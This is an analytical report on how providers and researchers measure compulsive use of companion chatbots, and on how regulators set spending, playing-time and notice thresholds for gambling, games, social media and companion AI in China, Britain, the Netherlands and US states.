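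A company's logs also don't show its users' activity on other companies' apps. Someone who spends forty minutes on each of three companion apps looks like a moderate user to all three companies, and someone who leaves one app for another looks as if they have recovered. Gambling regulators have the same difficulty with players who hold several accounts, but a chatbot user can switch without moving any money.

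Logs also don't show what the user intended. Two people may have identical logs even though only one of them wanted to stop at midnight. If a person has never set a limit or tried to quit, the provider can learn whether they wanted to stop only from what they write or by asking them.

### What OpenAI found in ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI has studied its users' conversations on a scale that outside researchers can't match. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, it ran about 36 million automated classifications on more than 3 million conversations, without anyone reading them. The study focused on ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode and compared a random sample of its users with "power users", who had been among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

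Signs of emotional use were concentrated in a small group. Among about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English, the majority rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few of them did so in more than half of their conversations. OpenAI also followed the power users who had been active on at least 14 days. The rate of these signs stayed level or fell for most of them, but rose for a small number. Comparing users with their own past is meant to find these people, but OpenAI couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or events in their lives had caused the rise.

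OpenAI also surveyed users and received 4,076 replies. It compared replies with conversations for only around 400 people, because the comparison was limited to respondents who mostly spoke English. People who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often, which suggests that the classifiers detect something users recognize in themselves. But the survey mainly asked whether people saw ChatGPT as a tool or a companion. It can't validate a measure of compulsive use, because a contented user may also call ChatGPT a friend.

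OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.15 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.03 percent of messages, show potentially heightened emotional attachment to it. OpenAI looked for patterns such as exclusive attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations.

The 0.15 percent figure does not measure the share of users who are addicted. OpenAI calls it an initial estimate and accepts some false positives in order to find more of the real cases. If its detector wrongly flagged one in a thousand unaffected users, those errors would account for two-thirds of the 0.15 percent. Missed cases would lower the estimate. The figure is also a weekly share, so it doesn't show how many people are affected at some point in a year, and it comes from a general assistant, so it can't be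 used as the rate for an app built for romance.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer share. It has developed safety summaries to help ChatGPT recognize risks that become clear only over time, but currently limits this work to self-harm and harm to others.

### Donated chats

Outside researchers usually have to ask users for their chat histories. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom donated a total of 464,687 messages from 4,664 chat sessions. The researchers used language models to summarize the sessions and identify their themes.

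People's stated reasons for using the app poorly predicted how they used it. Only 11.8 percent of those surveyed chose companionship as their main reason, but 51 percent used words such as "friend" or "partner" to describe their relationship with a chatbot. Among the donors, 92.9 percent had at least one conversation that the researchers classified as companionship. A provider that monitored only new users who gave companionship as their reason for joining would miss most of the relevant conversations.

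The 92.9 percent figure probably overstates companionship. A person counted after one companionship conversation, and the average session had about 100 messages. The researchers also found romantic role-play in 68 percent of sessions and "risky and dark" role-play in 31 percent, and they acknowledge that companion-like talk can be part of a story. They also report that only 47.8 percent of people whose main reason was something other than companionship had a companionship conversation, which is hard to reconcile with the overall figure.

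Zhang and colleagues found that people with a larger share of companionship sessions reported lower well-being. They found a similar association when they used people's own descriptions. It is less clear whether heavy use strengthened the association, because that result was significant for only one of their three measures of companionship. They also measured intensity of use with a questionnaire, even for people who had donated their chats. Unhappy people may have been more likely to seek company from a chatbot, which could explain the association.

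In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 155 donated chat transcripts from 130 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, and removed 41 that consisted only of role-play. Human coders searched the other 114 for 14 behaviors related to emotional overreliance and 35 kinds of harm. They found at least one of the behaviors in 63 percent of the transcripts, and harm linked to the chatbot in 12 (10.5 percent).

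The 63 percent includes a lot of ordinary companionship. The two most common behaviors were sharing one's private life and treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, and Nguyen and colleagues stress that neither is harmful in itself. As in OpenAI's data, a few people accounted for most of the total. Five transcripts contained 61 percent of the messages showing any of the behaviors.

The study found almost no sign of compulsive use, with only one example of compulsive return among 12,726 user messages. Teenagers on Reddit far more often described being unable to stop, partly because Namvarpour and colleagues had searched for such posts. People may also be more willing to tell a forum than their companion that they want to quit. Another reason is that many of the donated histories were too short to show a pattern of quitting and returning. Among the 63 people whose records had usable times,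 half had histories spanning about two and a half hours or less.

### How text classifiers work and where they fail

The classifiers in these studies are mostly language models with written instructions. OpenAI's instructions give the model a question, such as whether a user is distressed that the chatbot is unavailable, and examples of what to look for. The model reads a message in the context of earlier ones and answers yes, no or unsure. To save computing, OpenAI first checks each conversation for five broad themes, including loneliness, dependence and problematic use. It has 20 narrower classifiers and runs only those related to the themes it finds. The first check could miss a brief but important remark in a conversation about cooking.

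Broad definitions cause other errors. OpenAI's classifier for distress at unavailability also counts frustration when the chatbot fails "to serve the user's purpose". A programmer swearing at a wrong answer could meet that definition even if they wouldn't mind ChatGPT going offline for a day.

Long conversations are more likely to trigger a false alarm. In one version of OpenAI's method, a single flagged message is enough to flag the whole conversation. If a classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of messages and its errors are independent, it will flag about 10 percent of harmless conversations with 10 messages and 63 percent of those with 100. The heaviest users tend to produce the most text, so these false alarms can make heavy use look unhealthy when it isn't. For the platform analysis, the model judged each conversation as a whole, so this calculation doesn't apply, but a long conversation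 still has more chances to include something suspicious.

Role-play is the hardest problem for companion apps. "I can't sleep, I can't stop thinking about you" may express the user's own feelings or be a line of fiction. Nguyen and colleagues removed a quarter of their transcripts by hand for this reason. A company with millions of users can't do that. Some fiction still seems to have remained: one of the 12 transcripts with harm centers on a fictional breakup, and an example of treating the chatbot as a genuine companion comes from a user who asked about its "life as a spy".

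A classifier that excludes all role-play, though, would miss some of the people most likely to need help, because some of the compulsive users whom Shen and colleagues studied were absorbed in role-play. For these users, a provider would do better to look at limits, deletions and sleep, which don't depend on whether the text is fictional.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether three openly available language models could find the 14 behaviors. For 12 of them, at least one combination of model and instructions met the researchers' standard. No model found any examples of the other two, compulsive return and having no need to talk to other people, which are the behaviors closest to lost control and neglected relationships. These were also the two rarest behaviors, with one and five examples, so the test shows little about how well a model could find them if there were more examples.

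The successes would look less impressive on real traffic, because the test sets had four negative messages for every positive one and most of these behaviors are far rarer. For example, users let the chatbot judge emotionally important questions in only 87 of the 12,726 user messages. The best result for this behavior was an F1 score of 0.93, which combines sensitivity and precision. If both were 93 percent, the model wrongly flagged about 1.75 percent of the negative messages. At those rates, it would correctly flag 81 of the 12,726 messages and wrongly flag about 220, so only 27 percent of its flags would be correct. The true figure may be higher, because half of the negative test messages were deliberately difficult, or lower, because the researchers chose the best of many combinations for each behavior.

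### Do people know how much they use?

Researchers need logs partly because people usually can't report their own use accurately. In a 2021 meta-analysis of digital media use, Parry and colleagues found that self-reports correlated only moderately with logged use, and that scores for problematic use correlated with it even more weakly.

A survey can accurately estimate how much a group of gamblers typically deposits even when most of them misjudge their own deposits. *Self-reported Deposits Versus Actual Deposits in Online Gambling* (Auer, Hopfgartner and colleagues, 2023) compared 639 players' estimates of their deposits over the past 30 days with an online casino's records. The median estimate was €230, close to the true median of €226, because overestimates and underestimates largely cancelled out. But only 26 percent of the estimates were within 10 percent of the true amount. A quarter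 were too high by at least 88 percent, and another quarter were too low by at least 37 percent.

Heavier depositors were more likely to underestimate. Among the tenth of players who deposited least, 15 percent gave too low a figure, compared with 56 percent among the tenth who deposited most. If chatbot users make similar mistakes, questionnaires will understate use by the heaviest users, who are of most concern.

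Even these results may overstate how accurately players estimate their deposits. Auer and colleagues excluded the 56 percent of records in which players estimated that they had deposited nothing, although every player in the data had made a deposit. Some of these players may have entered zero just to see the real figure, but others may have badly underestimated their deposits.

Deposits are also easier to remember than messages, because people make fewer of them, often in round numbers. Auer and colleagues cite an Australian study by Heirene and colleagues in which people estimated how many bets they had placed in 30 days. Only 7 percent came within 10 percent of the true number, and 70 percent guessed too low. Estimating how many messages you have sent to a chatbot is probably more like estimating bets than deposits.

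Logs should replace self-reports for time, frequency and spending, but not for distress or loss of control. Bad questionnaires could partly explain the weak link between problem scores and logged use, but the link would also be weak if many heavy users had no problem. An evaluator needs both logs and self-reports from the same people.

### Monitoring and privacy

To find signs of compulsive use in text, a provider has to analyze some of the most private things its users write. In Zhang and colleagues' data, 61 percent of the conversations with high self-disclosure involved emotional distress and 18 percent involved suicidal thoughts. Such conversations also contain details about partners, relatives and friends who never agreed to the analysis.

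The results of the analysis are sensitive too. For its study, OpenAI stored the classifiers' labels without the conversations, but it linked the labels to internal user identifiers to follow people over time. A record that someone is probably dependent on a chatbot could embarrass them if it leaked, and might interest an insurer or the other side in a custody dispute. It could also help a company identify the customers least likely to cancel, a double use that one gambling supplier's system already allowed. Nguyen and colleagues warn against similar uses of these signals to increase engagement, and recommend collecting as little data as possible.

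Monitoring may also change what people write. Users who know that a warning could be triggered if they say they can't stop may avoid saying so. That would weaken the best evidence in the text and leave them without a place to discuss the problem. The effect would probably be stronger if other people might find out. OpenAI already sends parents safety notifications about teenagers' use of ChatGPT, and has described plans to notify another person when a user may need support. Nguyen and colleagues argue that more intrusive responses should require stronger evidence, and that automated detection alone should never justify a high-stakes response.

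A provider can start with timestamps, which are less intrusive to analyze than message text. From these it can calculate the number of days of use, changes from a user's own past, the longest gap in use each night, and how use returns to normal after an outage. If the provider also recorded settings, it could track limits and pauses, the most promising of the behavioral signs. Timestamps can't distinguish a lonely evening from a late night of homework, or show whether a user is unhappy about either.

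A few months of message times can reveal private details, such as when someone sleeps, works nights or falls ill. An app could analyze the times on the user's phone and show them the results without sending anything to the company. If the company needs the data, it could keep daily totals instead of exact times and delete the totals after a few months.

A provider could then ask users directly instead of reading their chats. If a user has removed the same limit five times in a month and is sleeping less, the app could ask whether they are using it more than they want to and whether it is getting in the way of anything. In the University of Sydney's betting study, asking customers also helped more than adding extra months of records. Some users will deny a problem, as some gamblers do, but asking gives them a chance to say what they intended and what problems the late nights are causing, which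 timestamps don't show.

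## What thresholds have regulators set for gambling, games and social media?

Regulators have set exact limits on money and time, but they based few of them on data about harm. Most come from income or spending statistics, the rules for an older product, or political judgment. Deposit limits seem to reduce what people lose with each company, while national limits on playing time have had little measurable effect. None of the evaluations shows that fewer people became addicted.

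The rules also differ in how they work. A hard cap stops everyone it covers at the same point. A trigger makes a company check on a customer, who may then be allowed to continue. A default applies until the user or a parent changes it. Other rules ban or restrict a feature of the product without setting a limit for the user.

| Threshold | Kind | Status in late 2026 | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
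| Britain: net deposits over £150 in 30 days | Trigger for a check | In force | Share of customers to check |
| Britain: net deposits over £1,000 in 24 hours or £3,000 in 90 days | Trigger for a check | Decided, not in force | Spending and income data |
| Britain: £5 per online slot spin, or £2 under age 25 | Hard cap | In force | Casino rules; harm and income data for the lower cap |
| Netherlands: net deposits over €700 a month, or €300 under age 24 | Trigger for a check and a block | In force | Income statistics |
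| Germany: deposits of €1,000 a month across all companies | Cap that some players can raise | In force | Political judgment |
| China: one hour on Fridays, weekends and holidays for under-18s | Hard cap | In force | Political judgment |
| South Korea: no online games from midnight to 6 a.m. for under-16s | Hard cap | Abolished in 2022 | Political judgment |
| Virginia: one hour a day per social media service for under-16s | Default a parent can change | Challenged in court | Political judgment |

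### Spending checks in Britain

Online gambling companies in Britain must check for signs of financial trouble when a customer's net deposits (deposits minus withdrawals) exceed £150 in any 30-day period. Under the Gambling Commission's *Financial vulnerability check*, the company searches public records for bankruptcy, court judgments over debt and similar problems. It then considers the result alongside the other indicators of harm it monitors. Most customers can keep gambling during the check, and the company doesn't have to repeat it for 12 months.

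The UK government's 2023 policy paper *High stakes* proposed a check on gamblers after net losses of £125 in a month or £500 in a year. According to survey figures in the paper, 34 percent of adults had less than £125 a month to spend freely, as did 41 percent of those aged 18 to 24. Companies objected that they would have to recalculate losses after every transaction, so the Gambling Commission switched to net deposits and chose a threshold of £150, according to its *Regulatory decisions*. It expected this threshold to cover roughly the top 20 percent of accounts by spending.

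The final threshold therefore depends heavily on how many customers the commission wanted to check. If everyone gambled twice as much, the same method would produce a higher threshold, even though nobody could better afford the losses. The threshold also applies to each company separately, so someone could lose £140 with each of three companies in a month, £420 in total, without triggering a check.

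For heavier spenders, the commission plans financial risk assessments, which use data from credit reference agencies on missed payments and debt management plans. The Gambling Commission's *Commission to introduce Financial Risk Assessments in staged approach* (2026) sets these thresholds for net deposits:

| | Aged 25 and over | High-risk groups, such as under-25s |
|---|---|---|
| First stage, largest companies only | £5,000 in 24 hours | £2,500 in 24 hours |
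| Final stage | £1,000 in 24 hours or £3,000 in 90 days | £750 in 24 hours or £2,000 in 90 days |

None of these is in force yet. The Gambling Commission said in November that it would confirm the timetable for the first stage at the end of the year (Tupikova, 2026, *Gambling Commission Forms Financial Risk Check Groups*).

The final thresholds have some basis in income data. In the government's figures, only 11 percent of adults had £1,000 or more a month to spend freely, so a person who deposits that much in a day has usually deposited more than they can spare in a month. The 90-day threshold averages £1,000 a month, although the Gambling Commission originally proposed £2,000 in losses over 90 days, or about £670 a month.

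The first-stage threshold is much higher than those figures suggest, because the commission wants to start cautiously. Two cases in the government's paper show the effect. One customer lost £36,000 in four days, an average of £9,000 a day, and would have triggered an assessment. Another, whose annual income appeared to be £8,500, lost about £33,000 in three months. If spread evenly, those losses were about £370 a day and would have triggered an assessment only under the final 90-day threshold.

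The commission has found that high-spending customers are two to four times as likely as other consumers to have a debt management plan, and two to five times as likely to have defaulted in the past year. This is a good reason to check heavy spenders, but it doesn't show that harm starts at £1,000, and we learn little from it about people who get into trouble with smaller sums. One person told the commission's advisers that they had never bet more than £50, yet had ended up bankrupt and suicidal.

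The commission piloted the assessments only to see whether they were practical. Rhodes (2026) reports in *Financial risk assessments update* that fewer than 3 percent of accounts would need one and that 97 percent of those assessments would require nothing from the customer. Frudd (2026) notes in *Gambling Commission provides post-Pilot update on financial risk assessments* that companies took no action against any customer because of an assessment. The pilot therefore couldn't show whether assessments reduce harm.

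### A cap on slot machine stakes

Britain has capped stakes on online slots at £5 per spin since April 2025, and at £2 for players aged 18 to 24 since May 2025. Some games previously accepted up to £500 every 2.5 seconds. Unlike the spending checks, the cap has no exceptions, even for customers who can prove they are rich.

The government acknowledged that it had limited evidence that high stakes cause harm, and acted as a precaution. According to DCMS's *Government response to consultation on proposals for the introduction of a maximum* (2024), the department chose £5 because physical slot machines in casinos have the same limit. It had consulted on £2, £5, £10 and £15. Only 7 percent of respondents chose £5, while 44 percent chose £2 and nearly all the gambling companies wanted £10. Germany's limit is €1. The difference suggests that the two countries did not base their caps on the same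 evidence of harm.

The lower cap for young adults has more support. The department cites a problem gambling rate of 1 percent among people aged 16 to 24, compared with 0.3 percent overall, and notes that young adults generally have less money to spare. This justifies stricter protection for them, but it doesn't determine whether the cap should be £1, £2 or £3.

A player can still lose money quickly under either cap. At the minimum of 2.5 seconds per spin, someone can play 1,440 times an hour and stake £7,200 at £5 a spin. If the game keeps 5 percent of stakes, the average hourly loss is £360 at £5 a spin and £144 at £2. The larger loss is more than most adults in the government's survey could spend freely in a month.

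The cap also does not limit long sessions at low stakes. In company data from 2021, 87 percent of the stakes placed by customers whom companies had flagged as high risk were below £2. The department expected the cap to reduce revenue from online slots by 5.2 percent but could not estimate its effect on harm. The first evaluation of both the caps and the £150 check is due by the end of 2026 (Sutcliffe, 2026, *Evaluation update*).

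### Deposit limits in the Netherlands and Germany

The Dutch threshold comes more directly from income statistics. *Measurement of effect on online gambling* (2026), from the Dutch gambling regulator Kansspelautoriteit, describes rules in force since October 2024. If a player's net deposits with a company exceed €700 in a calendar month, or €300 for a player under 24, the company should normally block further deposits for the rest of the month. It can lift the block if it has reason to believe the player can afford to lose the money. Companies must also contact players who want to set a deposit limit above €350 a month, or €150 if they are under 24.

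The law firm Bird & Bird's *Update on affordability measures announced by the Dutch Gambling Authority* explains that the regulator started from 30 percent of net monthly income, the share it assumed people have for savings and leisure. The thresholds therefore correspond to take-home pay of about €2,330 a month for older players and €1,000 for younger ones. For an older player who takes home €1,500 a month, 30 percent is €450, but the fixed threshold would let them deposit another €250 before the company had to step in, unless it already knew their income.

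The first results look encouraging. Focus Gaming News' *Dutch gambling regulator reports positive results from player loss limits* reports that the share of older players depositing more than the threshold fell from 9.7 to 2.2 percent, and the share of younger ones from 12 to 1.9 percent. These declines are partly due to companies obeying the rule, since they had to block most of those deposits. The average monthly loss per account, a more informative measure, fell by 31 percent, from €116 in the eight months before the rules to €80 in the eight months after.

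But a player can get around a limit at one company by opening an account with another. According to Focus Gaming News' *Dutch gambling figures suggests protection measures may have hurt channeling*, the number of accounts in use each month rose from 1.29 million to 1.38 million, and the regulator thought the limit was the likely cause. It estimated that about 500,000 people held these accounts, an average of nearly three each. Someone with three accounts could deposit €2,100 a month without a check. The new accounts probably explain only a small part of the 31 percent fall in losses per account, though. Even with 7 percent more accounts, total losses would have fallen by about 26 percent.

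Players may also have moved to illegal sites, which would make the fall in harm smaller than the fall in losses. The regulator estimates that 91 percent of players use only legal sites, but that legal sites receive just 53 percent of the money. It notes that the new rules could have reduced legal sites' share of the money. That could have happened even if nobody switched. Suppose players lose €100 million on legal sites and €61 million on illegal ones, so legal sites have 62 percent of the total. If legal losses fall by 31 percent and illegal losses stay the same, the legal share drops to 53 percent.

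Evidence that people actually switch is weaker. Focus Gaming News' *Dutch study finds rise in traffic to illegal gambling sites* describes an increase in visits after the limits began, but the study came from an advisory board founded by a legal consultancy, and visits don't show how much anyone lost. In Britain, *UKGC Study* (2026) reports bank data showing that 91 percent of people who repeatedly paid illegal sites also used licensed ones. Of these people, 45 percent had scores indicating probable problem gambling. Many of the people whom limits are meant to protect already know of illegal sites, though this doesn't mean that limits drove them there.

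Germany deals with multiple accounts by applying one limit of €1,000 a month to a player's total deposits with all licensed companies. A central database tracks the total, and players can get a higher limit by showing that they can afford it. The federal states agreed on the sum in a treaty that took effect in 2021. The standard limit is the same for players of all incomes, and there is no lower one for young adults. The Dutch government also wants a single limit across companies, but this was still a proposal in July 2026, according to SBC News (2026).

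### Limits that players choose

British gambling companies must let customers set financial limits, and customers who raise a deposit limit must wait at least 24 hours for the change to take effect. In account data from 2018–19 cited by the government, 21.5 percent of accounts had a deposit limit, but more than a third of those limits were above £50,000 a month, which is so high that they protect almost nobody.

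The amounts that a company suggests strongly affect the limits customers set. In research by the Behavioural Insights Team, a British group that studies how people make decisions, the average limit fell by 45 percent when the menu offered amounts up to £250 instead of thousands of pounds. Customers could still type in a higher amount.

However, a lower limit doesn't necessarily reduce losses. One company told the government that 25 percent of customers gambled less after setting a limit and 6 percent gambled more, but people who set limits may already have decided to cut down. *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity* (Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring, 2019) avoids this problem by reporting a randomized trial in which only some customers of a gambling site were prompted to set a limit of any size. Many more of the prompted customers set one, but they did not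 lose less money.

Deposit limits also differ in whether they subtract withdrawals. Since September 30, 2026, British gambling companies have had to use the term "deposit limit" only for limits on gross deposits, which ignore withdrawals, according to Focus Gaming News' *British gambling operators granted more time to prepare for new deposit limit*. If a customer deposits £100, withdraws £80 and deposits another £50, their gross deposits are £150 and their net deposits are £70. A £100 net limit would allow the second deposit, but a £100 gross limit would block it.

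### Slower slots

Britain also regulates the design of online slots. In October 2021, it banned features that speed up play, required each spin to last at least 2.5 seconds, and barred games from celebrating payouts smaller than the bet. This last rule is better supported than most of the numbers above, thanks to experiments on losses disguised as wins.

The Gambling Commission's *Assessment of online games design changes* found strong evidence that players did not make up for slower games by betting more per spin. Sessions became shorter, and the Commission saw no sizeable shift to other gambling products. But in the roulette experiment by Newall and colleagues, players with slower games stayed longer.

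However, total revenue from slots continued to rise. The evaluation also could not show whether fewer people had gambling problems, because the national health survey had changed its methods. The Gambling Commission notes that many players had never used the banned features or played faster than the new limit allows, so the rules changed little for them.

### Playing hours in China and South Korea

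China has the strictest time limits for games. In 2007, it required online games to halve a minor's in-game rewards after three hours of play in a day and give none after five. In November 2019, it capped minors' play at 90 minutes on ordinary days and three hours on public holidays, and banned them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. Since September 2021, minors have been allowed to play online games only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays.

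In an ordinary week, the maximum therefore fell from ten and a half hours to three. Officials justified the change by citing parents' worries about addiction, not evidence that harm begins after an hour. Research on gaming disorder had not changed nearly enough in two years to justify such a large cut, so the new limit is best understood as a political choice.

The main independent evaluation, *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (Zendle and colleagues, 2023), found no benefit from the 2019 rules. The researchers analyzed records of more than seven billion hours of play from before and after the rules took effect. Accounts were 1.14 times as likely to play heavily in any given week afterward. The researchers had decided in advance to treat only a twofold change as meaningful, so they did not interpret this as a real increase.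 An analysis of the 2021 rules gave similar results.

The study is large, but its records did not show players' ages. If minors made up 20 percent of heavy players, and the rules had stopped all of them from playing heavily, the overall rate would have fallen by only 20 percent, well short of a twofold change. The estimate was precise enough to reveal a fall of that size, but only if adults' play stayed constant. A popular new game could have hidden the fall by increasing adults' play. The records also couldn't identify children who played on a parent's account. The study is therefore good evidence that the rules did not greatly reduce heavy play overall, but weaker evidence about their effect on minors.

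A Chinese games industry association reached a much more favorable conclusion in 2022, when it reported that more than 75 percent of minors played for less than three hours a week and that the problem of addiction was basically solved. The association had an obvious interest in telling the government that the rules had worked. Its figure also measures compliance rather than addiction, because three hours a week is the legal maximum.

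South Korea introduced a narrower ban in November 2011, which barred children under 16 from playing online games between midnight and 6 a.m. The hours were meant to protect sleep, which makes them easier to justify than a daily total, but the law did not cover most mobile games, and children could log in with a parent's identity number. Choi and colleagues (2018) used national surveys to study the ban in *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use, Internet Addiction, and Sleeping Hours in Korean Adolescents*. They found that internet use fell in the year after the ban began and then rose again, and concluded that the policy had no lasting practical effect.

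The rapid spread of smartphones in those years would have increased internet use with or without the ban. Total internet use is also a crude way to measure the effect of a rule about games at night. Still, a child who switched from a computer game to a phone at midnight would have lost just as much sleep. South Korea abolished the ban at the start of 2022 and kept a system that lets families choose their own blocked hours.

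### Time limits and addictive design on social media

The US state of Virginia passed a law in 2025 that limits under-16s to one hour a day on each social media service unless a parent changes the limit. It was due to take effect in January 2026, but NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, sued to block it on free speech grounds. Because the limit applies to each service separately, a teenager with five apps could spend five hours a day on them without asking a parent. Gambling deposit limits that cover only one company have the same gap.

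One hour is a common threshold, but it does not come from research identifying a safe limit. When TikTok set a 60-minute daily default for teenagers in 2023, it acknowledged that there was no agreed position on how much screen time is too much. Teenagers could continue within seconds by entering a passcode, so the default may have reminded them of the time but hardly limited their use. According to internal documents that NPR reported in 2024, a test of the tool reduced average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107.

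New York's SAFE for Kids Act of 2024 requires companies to get a parent's consent before showing minors feeds that an algorithm selects using their data, or sending them notifications about those feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. The law sets no daily limit on time spent. Its restrictions apply only after the state's attorney general has completed the rules.

The European Commission has focused most on design. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including those to users' physical and mental health. In February 2026, the commission issued preliminary findings that TikTok's addictive design had broken this law. It objected to infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalized recommendations. It also found that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how much time minors spent on the app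 at night and how often users opened it. TikTok rejected the findings, which are not final.

This approach doesn't require regulators to find a point at which use becomes harmful, which may not exist. It also puts the burden on the company instead of the child. But companies can't easily tell in advance what is acceptable. Night-time use and frequent opening of the app are signs that a platform should investigate, though both have innocent explanations, and the commission did not say how much of either is too much.

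Regulators who focus on design still eventually have to choose numbers. The commission suggested that TikTok introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night, but someone has to decide when those breaks should appear. Dutch rules already require gambling companies to show a reminder every 30 minutes, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Measures introduced to ensure better protection for online gamblers* (2024). For some chatbots, lawmakers have chosen intervals of two or three hours.

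## What do the new companion chatbot laws require, and does evidence support their numbers?

China, New York and California require companion chatbots to show some users a notice after two or three hours of continuous use. Neither number appears to come from research on when chatbot use becomes harmful, and similar notices have had small effects on gamblers. All three, along with several other US states, also restrict manipulative design, and some of those rules have stronger evidence behind them.

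### China's Interim Measures

China's rules for companion chatbots, the Interim Measures on human-like AI services, took effect on July 15, 2026. They cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide ongoing emotional interaction, such as comfort or company. Customer service bots, work assistants and educational tools are exempt unless they involve that kind of interaction. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's translation of the full text, includes these duties:

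- Providers may not pander to users so much that they induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage users' real relationships. They also may not make addiction, or the replacement of social contact, a goal of the service.
- Users must have an easy way to leave. When someone asks to stop, by button, voice or keyword, the provider must end the service promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there.
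- If a provider finds that a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction, it must remind them, with a pop-up or something equally noticeable, that the content comes from an AI.
- For every two hours of continuous use, it must remind the user to watch how long they are spending.

The exit rule has the best evidence. De Freitas and colleagues found in experiments that manipulative replies to a goodbye kept people chatting, and the rule appears to prohibit such replies.

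Providers may not offer anyone under 18 a virtual partner or relative, and they need a parent's consent to offer other companion services to children under 14. They must also provide a mode for minors with optional time limits.

Providers must carry out a safety assessment and send it to the provincial internet regulator when they launch a companion service, change it significantly, or reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The user thresholds measure size rather than danger, and they matter less because even a small provider needs an assessment at launch. The assessment must cover how long people use the service, but the list of required topics doesn't mention dependence, so a company could complete one without finding out how many users have tried and failed to cut down.

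The fines are low for a large company. The maximum is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), for violations that harm someone's life or health. In serious cases, regulators can order a company to stop providing the service, which would cost it far more.

### Who receives the two-hour notice

The draft, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), was stricter about long sessions. Any user who continued for more than two hours would have received a pop-up instruction to pause. The final text requires only a reminder, every two hours, to pay attention to the time.

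Lawyers disagree about who must receive the two-hour reminder under China's final rules. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists it as a duty toward users who show signs of excessive dependence. On that reading, a company that never identified anyone as dependent would never have to show the reminder. In City-Yuwa's translation, the reminder is in a separate sentence that mentions only continuous use. *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, also lists the reminder separately from the duty toward dependent users. The reminder therefore probably applies to everyone, as it did in the draft.

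Neither the draft nor the final text defines "excessive dependence" or sets a threshold for it. The draft would have required providers to assess how dependent their users were and to intervene when they found addiction. The final text drops that requirement. Providers must still be able to warn about excessive dependence, but they have to show a pop-up only when they find signs of it, so a company that looks less carefully will have to show fewer pop-ups. Gambling companies have a similar incentive to set their thresholds too high.

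A technical standard may eventually fill the gap. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, explain that Chinese regulators often write general requirements and leave the definitions to standards bodies, one of which had already invited submissions for a standard to accompany these rules. They describe a proposal by the legal scholar Hong Yanqing to count a conversation as emotional interaction if it meets two of three conditions: the AI is actively recognizing emotions, the results affect its replies, and it has a "structured empathetic style". That would settle which conversations the rules cover, but not which users are too dependent. Two weeks after the rules took effect, Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reported that a standards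 official said the supporting standards still needed work.

### State laws in the United States

New York's first companion chatbot law took effect in November 2025. Users must get a notice that they are not communicating with a human, both at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues. The law covers adults as well as children, and the notice doesn't have to suggest a break.

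California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to remind users at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. This requirement applies only to users the company knows are minors.

An earlier version of the California bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps against rewards given "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions", which is almost exactly the definition of variable rewards. Legislators removed the provision before the bill passed. It would have been hard to apply because ordinary chatbot replies vary in quality without anyone planning a reward schedule. Nobody has shown that this variation makes people use chatbots compulsively.

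According to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

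Ten of the twelve laws, all except New York's and Rhode Island's, add protections for minors. They generally require companies to take reasonable measures against techniques that maximize engagement, such as offering points or rewards, and against emotional manipulation, such as discouraging a child from seeking help from adults. Washington's law also covers chatbots that act lonely, guilty or abandoned when a minor tries to end a conversation. Connecticut's law goes further and bans a company from offering minors a chatbot if the company could reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions.

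Companies must guess what a court or regulator will accept as "reasonable measures." Colorado's attorney general proposed rules on August 11, which Tobey and colleagues think could affect how the state enforces its law. Colorado also requires companies to estimate users' ages with commercially reasonable methods, while most of the other laws apply their protections for minors only when a company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor.

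### New York's second law

New York's governor signed a much more detailed law, S9051B, on October 28, 2026. According to Brinsa's *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (2026), the law restricts twelve categories of features for users under 18, including suggesting that the AI has human emotions, implying a personal relationship, flattery, and unprompted questions about the user's feelings. Companies must treat every user as a minor until they establish that the user is an adult. The law's definition of covered products doesn't depend on whether a company markets them as companions, so it can also cover general assistants.

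The trial by Kirk and colleagues supports some of these restrictions, because warmer chatbots made people somewhat more attached. But the participants were adults, and the trial changed warmth and flattery together, so it can't show which of New York's categories matters most.

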